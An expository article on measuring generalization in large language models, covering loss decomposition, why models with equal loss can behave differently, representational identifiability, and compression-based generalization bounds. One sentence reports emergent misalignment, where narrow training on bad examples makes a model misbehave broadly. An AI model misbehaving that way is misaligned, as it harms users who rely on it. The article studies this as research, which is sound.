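# Measuring generalization in large language models: candidate measures and how to validate them

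## What a generalization measure is and what it is meant to predict

Generalization is a trained model's ability to perform well on inputs outside its training data. A generalization measure is a number, computed from the trained model, that is meant to predict how the model will behave on such inputs. Researchers developed most of these measures for image classifiers, which can fit their training set almost perfectly and may still get new images wrong. For large language models, the standard score is the average error in predicting text from outside the training set. This error is usually almost the same as the error on training text, yet two models with the same score can respond quite differently to an unusual prompt.

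### Next-token prediction and its loss

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of, say, 50,000 entries. Given a stretch of text, it computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had people play a game of guessing what comes next in a text to estimate how predictable written English is. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) points out that developers now train language models essentially to get better at Shannon's game.

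The score is the cross-entropy loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next token. With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats. The loss is 0 nats for a token given probability 1, 0.69 for probability 1/2, and 4.6 for probability 1/100.

Suppose that after the words "She poured a glass of", the next token is "water" half the time, "wine" a quarter of the time and "milk" a quarter of the time. If a model gives these tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, its expected loss at this point is −(0.5 ln 0.7 + 0.25 ln 0.2 + 0.25 ln 0.1), or about 1.16 nats. A model with exactly the right probabilities would still have an expected loss of about 1.04 nats, because the next token is uncertain. This minimum is the entropy of the next token. The remaining 0.12 nats are the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the part of the loss that comes from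 the model's probabilities being wrong.

The same split holds on average over all contexts:

cross-entropy loss = entropy of the text + KL divergence

The entropy is the same for every model, and the KL divergence is zero only when the model's probabilities match the true ones for all text that the data distribution can produce. Nobody knows the true probabilities of human text, so we can measure only the sum of the two terms, the loss, which is an upper limit on the entropy. Scheibner and colleagues ran four open models over English web pages and found that the loss per character was still falling when the context reached about 10,000 characters.

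In pretraining, developers adjust the model's weights (its numerical parameters) to lower this loss on an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning then trains the pretrained model further on new data or with a new objective, for example to make it follow instructions. In-context learning does not change the weights. The prompt contains a few worked examples of a task, and the model infers the task from them and performs it on a new case.

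### Three parts of the test loss

*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) divides the expected loss on new text into three parts. The irreducible error is the entropy just described. The approximation gap is the training loss minus that entropy, and it can arise because the model is too small or because training did not find its best weights. The generalization gap is the expected loss on new text from the training distribution minus the training loss. In an invented but plausible example, the entropy is 1.70 nats per token, the training loss is 2.00 and the expected loss on new text is 2.01. The approximation gap is then 0.30 and the generalization gap is 0.01. Apart from sampling noise in the training text, the two gaps add up to the KL divergence.

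For language models that pass over their data only once or a few times, the generalization gap tends to be extremely small compared with the other two parts. At each training step, the optimizer takes a small batch of text, computes the loss on it and shifts the weights slightly to reduce that loss. If no text repeats, the weights do not yet depend on the batch when its loss is computed, so that loss is an unbiased estimate of the loss on new text. Aitchison (2024), in *Why you don't overfit, and don't need Bayes*, concludes that training for one epoch, a single pass over the data, optimizes the test loss itself. *One Epoch Is All You Need* (2019) had already concluded that the average training loss over the last few batches is approximately the test loss.

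The argument applies to each batch only before the model trains on it. Afterwards the weights depend on that text, and the loss on it will usually be a little lower than on fresh text, though one small update among a great many has little effect. From the second epoch onward, the argument no longer applies, because the model has already trained on the text in every batch.

*Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) still describes a single pass over the data as the usual assumption, but Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, report that pretraining increasingly repeats data because the stock of public human text grows more slowly than developers' demand for it. A little repetition did little harm in their experiments, where a token in its second epoch was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a fresh one. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half after four or five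 epochs when the training budget was small relative to the model, and after about ten when it was large. Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, repeated small collections of 10 to 100 million tokens. The loss on text outside the training set was lowest after roughly 9 to 14 epochs and then rose, while the training loss kept falling. The tiny gap between the two losses therefore results from plentiful data, and it can open again when data run short.

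Something similar holds for image classifiers, which normally train for many epochs. *The Deep Bootstrap Framework* (2020) compared models trained by the same procedure on reused images and on new images at every step, and found similar test performance until the model trained on reused images had converged.

### Bounds and measures

Classical learning theory developed around the generalization gap. Its theorists asked when learning from a finite sample carries over to new cases and obtained clean guarantees for simple systems. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) judge that neural networks generalize better than those theories can guarantee or explain.

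The guarantees are generalization bounds. A bound is a proved upper limit on a model's expected loss on new data, and it holds with a stated probability, such as 99 percent, over the random draw of the training data. A bound can be true but too high to be useful. Guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of about 11 nats per token, so a limit above 11 is called vacuous because blind guessing would meet it. Finzi and colleagues describe a typical case with a training loss of around 2 nats. Under their bound, a slightly altered and compressed copy of the model could do up to 1.8 nats worse on new tokens. That limit is far from vacuous, but 1.8 nats is far larger than the gaps researchers observe.

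A generalization measure doesn't need to be backed by a theorem. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) tested about 40 candidates on image classifiers. It uses the term "complexity measure" for a quantity that should rise and fall with some aspect of generalization, so that lower complexity usually goes with a smaller generalization gap. Two examples are the overall size of the weights and sharpness, which is how much the loss rises when the weights are perturbed.

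Generalization bounds and generalization measures overlap, since many bounds have a measure as their main term. In such a bound, the upper limit on the generalization gap rises with the measure. Experiments are needed to determine whether the actual gap does too, because a loose bound may contain a quantity that ranks models well or badly. A measure such as sharpness can also come from an empirical observation and be useful without any proof.

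Jiang and colleagues state the usual rule that a measure may use the trained model, the optimizer and the training data, but not a validation set, which is data held out of training to check the model. With a validation set, one could simply estimate the test loss, and there would be nothing left to predict. In *Evaluating natural language processing models with generalization metrics* (2022), Yang, Theisen and colleagues favour a stricter rule that allows only the model's weights, because outsiders can rarely obtain the web-scale training sets of language models.

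### Three things a measure may have to predict

Generalization measures have traditionally been meant to predict the generalization gap, which is a poor target for choosing between models. Yang, Theisen and colleagues show why with an example. Suppose model A has a training loss of 2.0 and model B has one of 2.2, and a measure correctly ranks A's gap as larger. If the gaps are 0.30 for A and 0.05 for B, B has the lower test loss (2.25 against 2.30). If they are 0.15 and 0.05, A has the lower test loss (2.15 against 2.25). Ranking the gaps correctly therefore doesn't settle which model is better. This problem mattered much less for image classifiers, because their training error was close to zero and the gap was nearly equal to the test error. Language models rarely fit their training text so closely. After a single pass over the data, their gaps are also so small that ranking models by them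 may amount to ranking noise.

A measure can instead try to predict the test loss directly, as Yang, Theisen and colleagues recommend. This makes sense for someone who has downloaded a model and has no suitable data to test it on. Most developers have less need for such a measure because they can run the model on fresh text and compute the loss.

The remaining target is behaviour that the loss does not determine. In the example of the glass, a model that gives "wine" 0.1 and "milk" 0.2 has exactly the same expected loss as the model that gives them 0.2 and 0.1. This difference disappears as both models approach the true probabilities, but other differences remain even at the lowest possible loss, which is called non-identifiability. *Position* (Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues, 2024) gives three kinds of behaviour that the test loss does not determine: how a model continues prompts unlike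 anything in its training text, whether it learns from examples in the prompt, and how well it responds to fine-tuning.

This kind of behaviour is the main concern here because held-out loss helps least in predicting it and it has often surprised researchers. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) cites emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it misbehave surprisingly broadly. The paper concludes that researchers cannot yet predict such effects well and rely on rules of thumb from earlier experiments.

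With this change of target, the ban on validation data should instead exclude the behavioural test that the measure is meant to predict. Loss on held-out text from the training distribution no longer amounts to the target itself. It becomes the obvious baseline, and a new measure has to add predictive information beyond it.

### The interpolation regime and the saturation regime

The older and the newer concern each correspond to an idealized situation. In the interpolation regime, the training loss has reached its lowest possible value. Many settings of the weights achieve that value, but some do badly on new data, so the question is whether training has found one with a low test loss. Much of modern deep learning theory addresses this case.

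In the saturation regime, the test loss is also at its minimum, but more than one model can reach it. The term comes from *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2022), which applied it to models that fill in masked words. Liu, Xie and colleagues call a model saturated when its predicted probabilities equal the true ones, so that its loss equals the entropy. They could check this because they generated artificial text from sources whose probabilities they knew, and the unlimited supply of text prevented overfitting. They studied how well saturated models transfer to other tasks. Reizinger and colleagues extended the idea to next-token models, and to in-context learning and unusual prompts.

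On a finite body of text, the two minima in this definition conflict. A model reaches the lowest training loss by memorizing which token followed each context, which would make it badly overconfident on new text. Saturation therefore describes the limit of infinite data, where the training loss and the expected loss are equal.

How close real models come to this limit is uncertain. In 2022, Liu and colleagues considered it computationally out of reach for real large-scale data. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) estimates the limit for recent web text by extrapolating from the losses of several model families. It measures loss in nats per byte so that models with different vocabularies can be compared. Its best estimate of the limit is 0.317, with a range from 0.260 to 0.334, and the best open-weight model tested had a loss of 0.334.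 If the limit is 0.317, about 5 percent of that model's loss is still reducible; if it is 0.260, 22 percent is. The top of the range is not very informative, because the fit allowed limits up to 0.352 and the researchers cut the range off at the lowest loss any model had reached.

With real text, then, nobody can certify that a model is saturated. Researchers can instead compare matched-loss models, whose pretraining losses are nearly equal, and check that the remaining difference in loss does not explain the difference in behaviour.

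## Why models with the same loss can behave differently

Cross-entropy loss is an average over the training distribution, so each context counts in proportion to how often it occurs. Very rare contexts barely affect the loss, and those that never occur don't affect it at all. Building on this observation, Reizinger and colleagues argue in *Understanding LLMs Requires More Than Statistical Generalization* (2024) that some of the qualities people value in language models do not follow from a low test loss and need a separate explanation.

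Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data distribution determines it, so that every perfect fit to the distribution gives the same value. In language models, each of the three kinds of behaviour listed earlier is exactly or approximately unidentifiable, and the reasons differ.

### Prompts that the training distribution never produces

The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. To recover one of those conditional probabilities from the distribution over texts, we divide:

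p(next token | prompt) = p(prompt followed by that token) / p(prompt)

If the prompt never occurs, this is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. The network still computes probabilities for the next token, as it does for any input, but they don't affect the loss.

Reizinger and colleagues demonstrated this with transformers, the standard type of network for language models, trained on strings of the form aⁿbⁿ, such as ab, aabb and aaabbb. Every such string has equal numbers of a's and b's, and every a comes before every b. They then gave the models out-of-distribution prompts in which a b already came before an a. No continuation can fix the order, but a model can still make the numbers equal. After "bba", for example, it can add one a and stop.

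With ordinary training, the models followed the equal-numbers rule on 43.7 ± 4.7 percent of these prompts across 20 random seeds (the numbers that fix the random choices in a training run), although nothing in the loss rewarded this. Two other kinds of model had nearly the same validation loss. An adversarially trained model, steered away from the rule, followed it on none of the prompts, while an "oracle" model, steered towards it, followed it on 83 percent.

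Validation loss could not have distinguished these models. The two extremes came from deliberate steering, so they show what is possible at the same loss but provide little evidence about what ordinary training is likely to produce. Since the loss favors none of these models over the others, the 43.7 percent must result from the architecture and the training method, and it therefore measures their inductive bias.

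It is easy to design an artificial language in which some prompts have exactly zero probability, but hard to show that a prompt has zero probability in human text, because someone may eventually write almost anything. Rare prompts therefore matter more in practice.

### Abilities that show only on rare prompts

Ordinary text seldom looks like a prompt for in-context learning, such as a list of French words with their English translations that ends with an untranslated word. Reizinger and colleagues prove that two models can be arbitrarily close in KL divergence even though only one of them learns in context.

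The idea of the proof is to start with a model that learns in context and make a copy that differs only in its answers after a chosen set of such prompts. The two models agree everywhere else, so

KL divergence between them = probability of the chosen prompts × average KL divergence on those prompts

The first factor can be as small as we like, because prompts with more examples are rarer. The second stays finite as long as the copy gives every token a nonzero probability, so the product can also be as small as we like.

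Some invented numbers give a sense of scale. Suppose the chosen prompts make up one in a million of the contexts in which the model predicts a token. After each of them the original gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 and a wrong answer 0.01, which are also the true probabilities. The copy swaps the two. On these prompts, its KL divergence is

0.99 ln(0.99/0.01) + 0.01 ln(0.01/0.99) = 0.98 ln 99 ≈ 4.5 nats

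which is a very large error. Averaged over all contexts it is 4.5 × 10⁻⁶ nats. If we drew 100,000 contexts at random to test the models, the sample would contain none of the altered prompts about nine times out of ten, and the measured losses would then be exactly equal. Yet anyone who tried the copy on those prompts would see it fail nearly every time.

The proposition gives no reason to think that training would find a model that behaves normally except on one prompt format, and such a model sounds contrived. Experiments with small networks are more suggestive. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023) describes transformers trained on sequences of examples and labels, with data chosen to strongly favour in-context learning. In-context learning appeared, as it had in earlier work that stopped training sooner. With much longer training it faded, and the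 networks relied increasingly on labels stored in their weights, while the training loss kept falling. This happened even when the context always contained an example that was enough to solve the task.

In the simplified setting of *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025), a hybrid strategy replaced the ability. The network still used the labels in the prompt, but matched them to examples according to what it had memorized in training. *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (2024) offers an explanation from another synthetic task, where a method that fits the training distribution slightly better, but may be more complex to represent, slowly displaces the method that works on out-of-distribution data. The KL divergence on familiar inputs fell slowly while the divergence on unfamiliar ones rose.

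In these experiments, the network that had lost the ability had the lower loss, so anyone choosing between the models by loss would have picked it. Still, the tasks were artificial, and large models trained on web text do learn in context. The experiments make it plausible that a model can lose an ability as its loss falls, but they don't show how often this happens at scale.

### Different weights that compute the same function

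Two models with different weights can give identical outputs for every input. For example, a toy network might multiply its input by a weight u and then by a weight v. It returns the input unchanged when u = v = 1, and also when u = 10 and v = 0.1.

Suppose we fine-tune both networks with one small gradient step, using the same data and learning rate. The step shifts each weight in proportion to that weight's effect on the output. The effect of u is proportional to v and the effect of v is proportional to u, so the product uv changes in proportion to u² + v². This sum is 2 for the first network and about 100 for the second, so the second network's behaviour changes about fifty times as much.

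The relation is more complicated in real networks, but Liu and colleagues found models with the same pretraining loss and architecture that performed differently on later tasks. A measure computed only from a model's outputs cannot detect the difference between the two toy networks. To predict fine-tuning in such a case, a measure has to use the weights, or at least how they respond to an update.

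### Does the argument apply to real models?

Real language models don't reach the lowest possible loss. In *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026), models with 180 million and 650 million parameters had losses of 3.13 and 2.79 nats on public-domain text. The smaller model was therefore at least 0.34 nats above the minimum, roughly 75,000 times the increase in loss from the swap in the example. Unfinished learning might therefore explain most differences between real models, which would make a theory of nearly perfect models irrelevant to them.

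The swap raises the loss by about the same amount wherever we start, though. If a model with a loss of 3.13 answers the rare prompts correctly, an altered copy that answers them wrongly has a loss of about 3.1300045. Saturation makes the argument simpler because it rules out the explanation that one model has learned more. Away from the minimum, models with equal losses can also differ on common prompts, as with the probabilities for wine and milk in the earlier example, so the loss determines even less about how they behave.

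Models with lower loss usually do better on benchmarks, but there are exceptions. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that pretraining loss predicts performance on downstream tasks regardless of model or data size. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examines successive checkpoints of Pythia 160M, an open model, on a task that requires choosing which of two names comes next in a sentence. Accuracy fell below chance and then recovered, while the loss on a fixed sample from the pretraining corpus fell steadily from 3.73 to 2.68 nats. For part of that period, therefore, a later checkpoint had a lower loss but did worse on the task.

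Even on common prompts, a model can also have a lower loss than another and be less accurate, because the loss depends on confidence. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) analyses cases in which a confident but wrong model has a better perplexity than a hesitant, more accurate one. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so the two always rank models alike. For example, on questions with two possible answers, a model that always gives the right answer a probability of 0.51 gets every question right and has a loss of 0.67 nats. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 on nine questions out of ten and 0.01 on the tenth gets only 90 percent right, but its loss is 0.47 nats.

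A harder objection to answer is that models trained in similar ways may behave alike, even if the loss would permit them to differ. The main evidence comes from *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025). Wieland Brendel co-wrote both this paper and the position paper. *LLMs on the Line* plots loss on general text against loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions for more than 6,000 checkpoints. Models trained on the same data lay close to a single curve. Size, context length and optimizer settings made almost no difference, and architecture made little. Even Llama, a transformer, and Mamba, a state-space model with a quite different architecture, lay close together. The researchers suggest that common architectures and training setups might have very similar inductive biases.

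Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, call this pattern the perplexity-capability correspondence. They illustrate it with six multiple-choice tasks and models of 4 to 268 million parameters. In their account, the data define a curve of capabilities, and the loss determines a model's position on it. The curve can be noisy and need not always rise, so models with equal loss have a similar spread of possible scores but not necessarily the same score.

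Mayilvahanan and colleagues compared a Llama and a Mamba model, each with about 420 million parameters, trained on the same collection of educational web pages. Both reached a loss of 2.90 on that collection, and their average benchmark losses were close, at 4.04 and 3.88. The gap was wider on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, where their losses were 5.73 and 5.27. For similar pairs trained on two other corpora, the average benchmark losses differed by only 0.02 and 0.03.

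Changing the data had a much larger effect. One Llama model was trained on the Pile, a mixed collection of texts, and another on C4, a cleaned crawl of the web. On the educational pages, which neither model had trained on, their losses were 3.32 and 3.29. The Pile model did much better on the exam questions of MMLU (4.46 against 5.33, where lower is better), while the C4 model did better on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible continuations (2.95 against 3.26). Two models can therefore have nearly equal losses on the same reference text but quite different strengths.

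These findings limit the argument without refuting it. They concern fairly ordinary benchmark questions, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues leave open whether models on the same curve also have similar representations and behaviour. Loss alone can't explain why similarly trained models agree, since other models with the same loss would disagree. Something about the shared data, architectures and optimizers leads them to similar solutions, and Reizinger and colleagues want a theory to provide this kind of explanation.

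None of these objections refutes the claim that models with equal loss can behave very differently. There is much weaker evidence that ordinary training often produces such differences when the data and the recipe are nearly the same. A new measure is probably most useful when models come from different corpora or unusual training methods, or when the prompts of interest are rare. For two models from one standard recipe, it may add little to what loss already predicts about performance on ordinary benchmarks.

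### Do similar outputs imply similar representations?

Some candidate measures use a model's internal representations, the vectors it computes when making a prediction. These measures could add little to a comparison of outputs if models with nearly the same output probabilities always had nearly the same representations. Identifiability researchers have studied whether they do, mostly for the last layer, where the mathematics is simplest.

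At that layer, a language model has a vector f(x) for the context x and a vector g(y) for each token y. It computes

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′))

where the sum runs over all tokens y′ in the vocabulary. The products f(x)·g(y) are called logits. Multiplying every context vector by an invertible matrix, and every token vector by the transpose of its inverse, leaves all the logits unchanged. Two models can thus have different vectors and identical outputs. An established theorem states that if the vectors span the whole space, models with exactly the same output distribution can differ only by such a linear transformation, apart from a constant shift of the token vectors.

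In many language models, the difference between the vectors for "easy" and "easiest" is parallel to the difference between those for "lucky" and "luckiest". *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) shows that, under suitable conditions, either all models with the same output distribution have such a regularity or none of them do.

Separately trained models almost never have exactly the same distribution, so the practical question is whether models with close distributions have similar representations. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves that a small KL divergence does not guarantee this. In the paper's example, each cluster of contexts points towards the vector of its most likely token. A second model arranges the same clusters and tokens differently, so that different ones are neighbours.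 As the token vectors grow longer, both models put almost all the probability on the same token in each context, so the KL divergence goes to zero. But no linear transformation turns one arrangement into the other.

In a simulation, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001 as the vectors grew, but the mean canonical correlation, which is 1 for linearly related representations, stayed at about 0.001. KL divergence weights each token by its probability, so changes among very unlikely tokens barely affect it, even though they can completely rearrange the representation. Rare tokens pose the same problem here as rare prompts did for in-context learning. At many points in a text only a few tokens are plausible, so KL divergence constrains the rest of the vocabulary poorly.

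The researchers found a similar rearrangement in two trained image classifiers. The truck cluster lay between the automobile and ship clusters in one, and between the automobile and horse clusters in the other. The test losses were 1.19 and 1.18, and the correlation between the representations was 0.55. The networks' outputs also differed considerably, with a KL divergence of about 1.13 nats. The two classifiers therefore had nearly equal loss but different predictions, so they do not directly test the theorem about nearly equal predictions. Their representations also had only two dimensions. In further experiments on synthetic data, wider networks had closer distributions and more similar representations, which gives some reason to expect that the representations of large models will differ less than the worst case allows.

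A follow-up by Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, replaces KL divergence with the average squared difference between the two models' logits, which gives every token equal weight. A small distance of this kind does guarantee similar representations. KL divergence provides a guarantee only if every token's probability stays above some floor τ:

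squared logit distance ≤ (4(ln τ)²/τ) × KL divergence

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the floor is at most 1/50,000, so the factor in brackets is at least 23 million. Even a KL divergence of 0.01 nats then guarantees only that the squared distance is below about 230,000, a bound too loose to be useful in practice.

The same researchers tested the difference by distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher. On a set of bird images, students trained with KL divergence classified the birds well, but a linear classifier could barely beat chance at reading attributes such as crest colour from the students' representations. Students trained to match the logits preserved far more of this information. But they also ended up closer to the teacher in KL divergence, so the experiment does not show what happens when the divergence is equal. It also used image models, so the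 size of the effect may not carry over to text.

*Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) extends the theory to earlier layers. It proves that these layers' representations are nearly determined up to rigid transformations, such as rotations, provided that the later layers do not stretch or compress distances too much. Under these results, a measure based on representations could still contain information that the loss misses. Whether that information predicts behaviour has to be tested empirically, because two models can arrange their vectors differently and still give the same answers.

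### Open questions about measures

Reizinger and colleagues end with a research agenda that covers generalization measures, transfer to new tasks, and inductive biases. The measures need, among other things, a formal account of the rare part of the distribution. Counting only strings with zero probability as rare is too strict for natural text, and any fixed threshold is somewhat arbitrary. Most rare strings are gibberish, so an average over all of them would mostly reflect how models handle gibberish. A useful theory would have to specify which rare prompts matter and how to compare models on them.

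They also ask how algorithmic complexity relates to compositional behaviour, the ability to combine familiar parts and rules in new ways. The algorithmic complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. In the aⁿbⁿ experiment, a model that represents the two rules separately could still produce equal numbers of a's and b's after a prompt has put them in the wrong order. A model that has learned a single procedure for complete, well-formed strings might have no sensible way to continue. If training favours functions with short descriptions, knowing which solution is simpler might help predict what the model does. No algorithm can find the shortest program in general, so any usable measure would have to approximate its length.

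A further question is whether researchers can prove generalization bounds for in-context learning, which would limit a model's error on a new task that it has to infer from examples in its prompt. Such a bound would have to account for how the pretraining tasks relate to the new one and how much the model can learn from a few examples. A bound on the average next-token loss does not limit this error, since the model with the swapped answers satisfies almost exactly the same bound as the original.

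## Statistical bounds computed for language models

Training picks one model out of an enormous number of possible ones, some of which would fit the training text well by luck alone, and a generalization bound has to allow for this. Traditional bounds do so in ways that depend on the number of parameters, and for networks with billions of parameters they give limits far above the loss of random guessing. Most of the bounds that fall below that level rely on compression. The shorter the file needed to reconstruct the trained model, the lower the limit.

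### How a compression bound works

Suppose we pick a model before seeing any data and then measure its average loss on m independent examples. If every loss lies in an interval of width Δ, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits how misleading the average can be:

probability that the expected loss exceeds the average by more than ε ≤ exp(−2mε²/Δ²)

Training breaks the first condition, because the optimizer uses those same examples to find the model. The remedy is to make the inequality hold for all possible models at once. Before seeing the data, we give each model h a share P(h), and the shares add up to at most 1. This assignment is the prior. If we accept an overall failure probability of δ, the inequality may fail for model h with probability δ × P(h). Setting the right-hand side equal to this and solving for ε gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

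expected loss ≤ training loss + Δ √((log 1/P(h) + log 1/δ) / 2m)

The complexity term, log 1/P(h), is small for a model that received a large share in advance. Any prior makes the bound valid as long as it does not depend on the training data, but most priors make it useless. A compression bound gives the largest shares to the models with the shortest descriptions. If a file of C bits is enough to reconstruct the model, then

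log 1/P(h) ≤ C log 2 + 2 log C

The last term accounts for marking where the file ends. The ideal C would be the model's algorithmic complexity, and the size of any compressed file of the model is an upper bound on it.

For example, if a classifier fits into 10,000 bits and was trained on a million examples, then with 99 percent probability its error rate on new examples is at most 5.9 percentage points above its training error. If the classifier took up 10,000 times as many bits, that margin would be 100 times as large and the bound would be vacuous. Whether the bound is useful therefore depends on the ratio of bits to examples, not on how training found the model.

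These bounds belong to a family called PAC-Bayes. In general, a PAC-Bayes bound applies to a model drawn at random from a distribution that may depend on the data. Its penalty contains the KL divergence between that distribution and the prior P. When the distribution puts all its probability on a single model h, the divergence is log 1/P(h).

### Why the predictions need smoothing

An error rate lies between 0 and 1, but log loss has no upper limit. If a model gives the next token a probability of 10⁻³⁰, its loss on that token is 69 nats, and a probability of zero makes the loss infinite. Even if no such token occurs in the training text, one could occur in new text, so there is no finite Δ to put into the formula.

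Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, solved this by mixing the model's prediction with a uniform guess over the V tokens of the vocabulary:

smoothed probability = (1 − α) × model's probability + α/V

Smoothing gives every token a probability of at least α/V, so the loss cannot exceed log(V/α). With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and α = 0.1, the maximum loss is 13.1 nats, and smoothing raises the loss on any token by at most 0.11 nats. With α = 0.001, the maximum is 17.7 nats and the increase is at most 0.001 nats. The best α balances a lower maximum against a larger increase. It can be chosen after training, because it counts as one more number in the model's description.

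### Whole documents as data points

Hoeffding's inequality requires independent examples, but the tokens in a text depend on one another. Lotfi and colleagues therefore treated each document as one example and used its average loss per token as the example's loss. The resulting guarantee covers new documents from the same source, though on the web some of these will be copies of training documents.

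The drawback is that m becomes small. Finzi and colleagues point out that modern language models have hundreds of times more parameters than their training sets have documents. A file with even one bit per parameter is therefore much too long. Lotfi and colleagues addressed this with SubLoRA, which trains a model so that very few numbers describe it. It starts from LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which writes the change in each weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices. SubLoRA then uses a fixed random projection to compute all the entries of these matrices from one much shorter vector. A random seed reproduces both the starting weights and the projection, so the file needs little more than the short vector, with its entries rounded to a few levels.

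They trained GPT-2 small, a model with 124 million parameters, on a collection of web pages with more than 9 billion tokens. They report losses in bits, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

| Training method | Bound (bits per token) | Loss on validation text |
|---|---|---|
| SubLoRA | 12.12 | 10.53 |
| LoRA only | 13.09 | 11.21 |
| Random projection only | 14.59 | 13.85 |
| Ordinary training | 70.76 | 4.35 |

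Blind guessing gives a loss of 15.62 bits per token, so the first three bounds are not vacuous. They were the first non-vacuous bounds for the pretraining of large language models. But the SubLoRA model often produced ungrammatical text, and the ordinary model, which was better by 6 bits per token, had a vacuous bound. As a generalization measure, the bound ranks the three compressed models correctly but puts the ordinary model, the best of the four, last.

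### Single tokens as data points

A training set has far more tokens than documents, and *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) counts each token as an example. At every position in the text, it compares the model's actual loss with the expected loss given all the earlier tokens. Whatever the earlier tokens were, this difference averages zero over the possible next tokens, so the running total of the differences is a martingale. Azuma's inequality extends Hoeffding's result to martingales, so the bound keeps its form, but m is now the number of tokens.

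With so many data points, the bounds can stay informative for much longer files, so rounding the weights of an existing model, which is called quantization, is enough. Using 2 bits per weight and a corpus of 1.2 trillion tokens, Lotfi and colleagues obtained bounds for models that people used in practice: 4.28 bits for LLaMA2-7B, 4.51 for LLaMA2-13B and 6.39 for LLaMA2-70B, compared with 14.97 for guessing. The versions fine-tuned for chat had looser bounds.

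A rough calculation shows why the largest model has the loosest bound. At 2 bits per weight, the 7-billion-parameter model takes up 14 billion bits, or about 0.012 bits per training token, and the 70-billion-parameter model takes up ten times as much. The square roots in the formula are then about 0.06 and 0.20, so if Δ is around 20 bits, the penalties are about 1.3 and 4 bits. The larger model's training loss is not low enough to make up the difference. With SubLoRA, by contrast, the smallest of five models had the loosest bound, though by at most 0.17 bits. Whether larger models get tighter bounds therefore depends on the compression method.

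To test whether such a loose guarantee covers more than trivial regularities, such as which words are common, Lotfi and colleagues computed the same bound for Markov chains. These predict the next token from a table of what followed the last few tokens in the training text. The best chain used one previous token and had a bound of 10.5 bits. With two tokens, the table was so large that the bound rose to 15.3 bits. GPT-2 models had lower bounds, 9.0 bits with only two previous tokens as context and 7.6 bits with 1,024, so their guarantee depends on patterns that a short table cannot hold.

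They also report that their bounds predict performance on other tasks, but their evidence is about the quantity being bounded, the expected loss on fixed contexts. They estimated this loss for GPT-2 models of different sizes, using LLaMA2-7B to supply new next tokens. The estimate had a correlation of 97.9 percent with the models' average accuracy on a set of downstream tasks. Ordinary test loss would probably correlate just as strongly, since larger models do better on all these measures. The bounds themselves got worse as the models grew, rising from 7.61 bits for the smallest GPT-2 to 10.47 bits for one with 774 million parameters.

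### A bound that takes the variation of the loss into account

Azuma's inequality allows for the loss to swing across the whole interval Δ at every token. In practice, the loss usually stays much closer to the value expected under the model's own probabilities. Finzi and colleagues proved an inequality that uses this fact. At each token, they compute the average loss the model would have if the next token were drawn from its own predicted distribution, and they measure how far the actual loss departs from that average. They summarize these departures over the training text in a single number, Σ.

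Their bound depends on the complexity C, which here stands for the length of the model's description in nats divided by the number of training tokens. Apart from a negligible term,

C = (parameters / tokens) × bits per parameter × log 2

The expected loss of the quantized and smoothed copy then exceeds the original model's training loss by at most

C log V + √(2C) + Σ√C + quantization gap

where the quantization gap is the increase in training loss caused by rounding the weights. In the earlier token-level bound, the large factor Δ multiplied the square root of the complexity. In this one, the corresponding factor log V multiplies C itself, which is much smaller than its square root when C is small.

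The limit of 1.8 nats mentioned earlier comes from Finzi and colleagues' worked example of this formula. The vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, so log V is about 11. The model has one parameter for every 20 training tokens, roughly the ratio that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computation. With 3 bits per parameter, C is about 0.10, which they round up to 1/9. They take 1/10 as typical for both Σ and the quantization gap.

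| Term | What causes it | Nats per token |
|---|---|---|
| C log V | Length of the model's description | 1.22 |
| √(2C) | Smoothing | 0.47 |
| Quantization gap | Rounding the weights | 0.10 |
| Σ√C | Variation of the loss | 0.03 |
| Total | | about 1.8 |

With a training loss of around 2 nats, the expected loss is therefore at most about 3.8 nats. If the same model had ten times as much training text, the formula would give a gap of about 0.4 nats.

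They tested the bound on Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters whose training text is public. They used 4 bits per parameter and checkpoints with about 20 training tokens per parameter, and left out the largest model because it did not quantize properly. The bound improved steadily with model size. Larger models had lower training loss, their loss varied less, and rounding their weights degraded them less, but the bound's two largest terms did not shrink.

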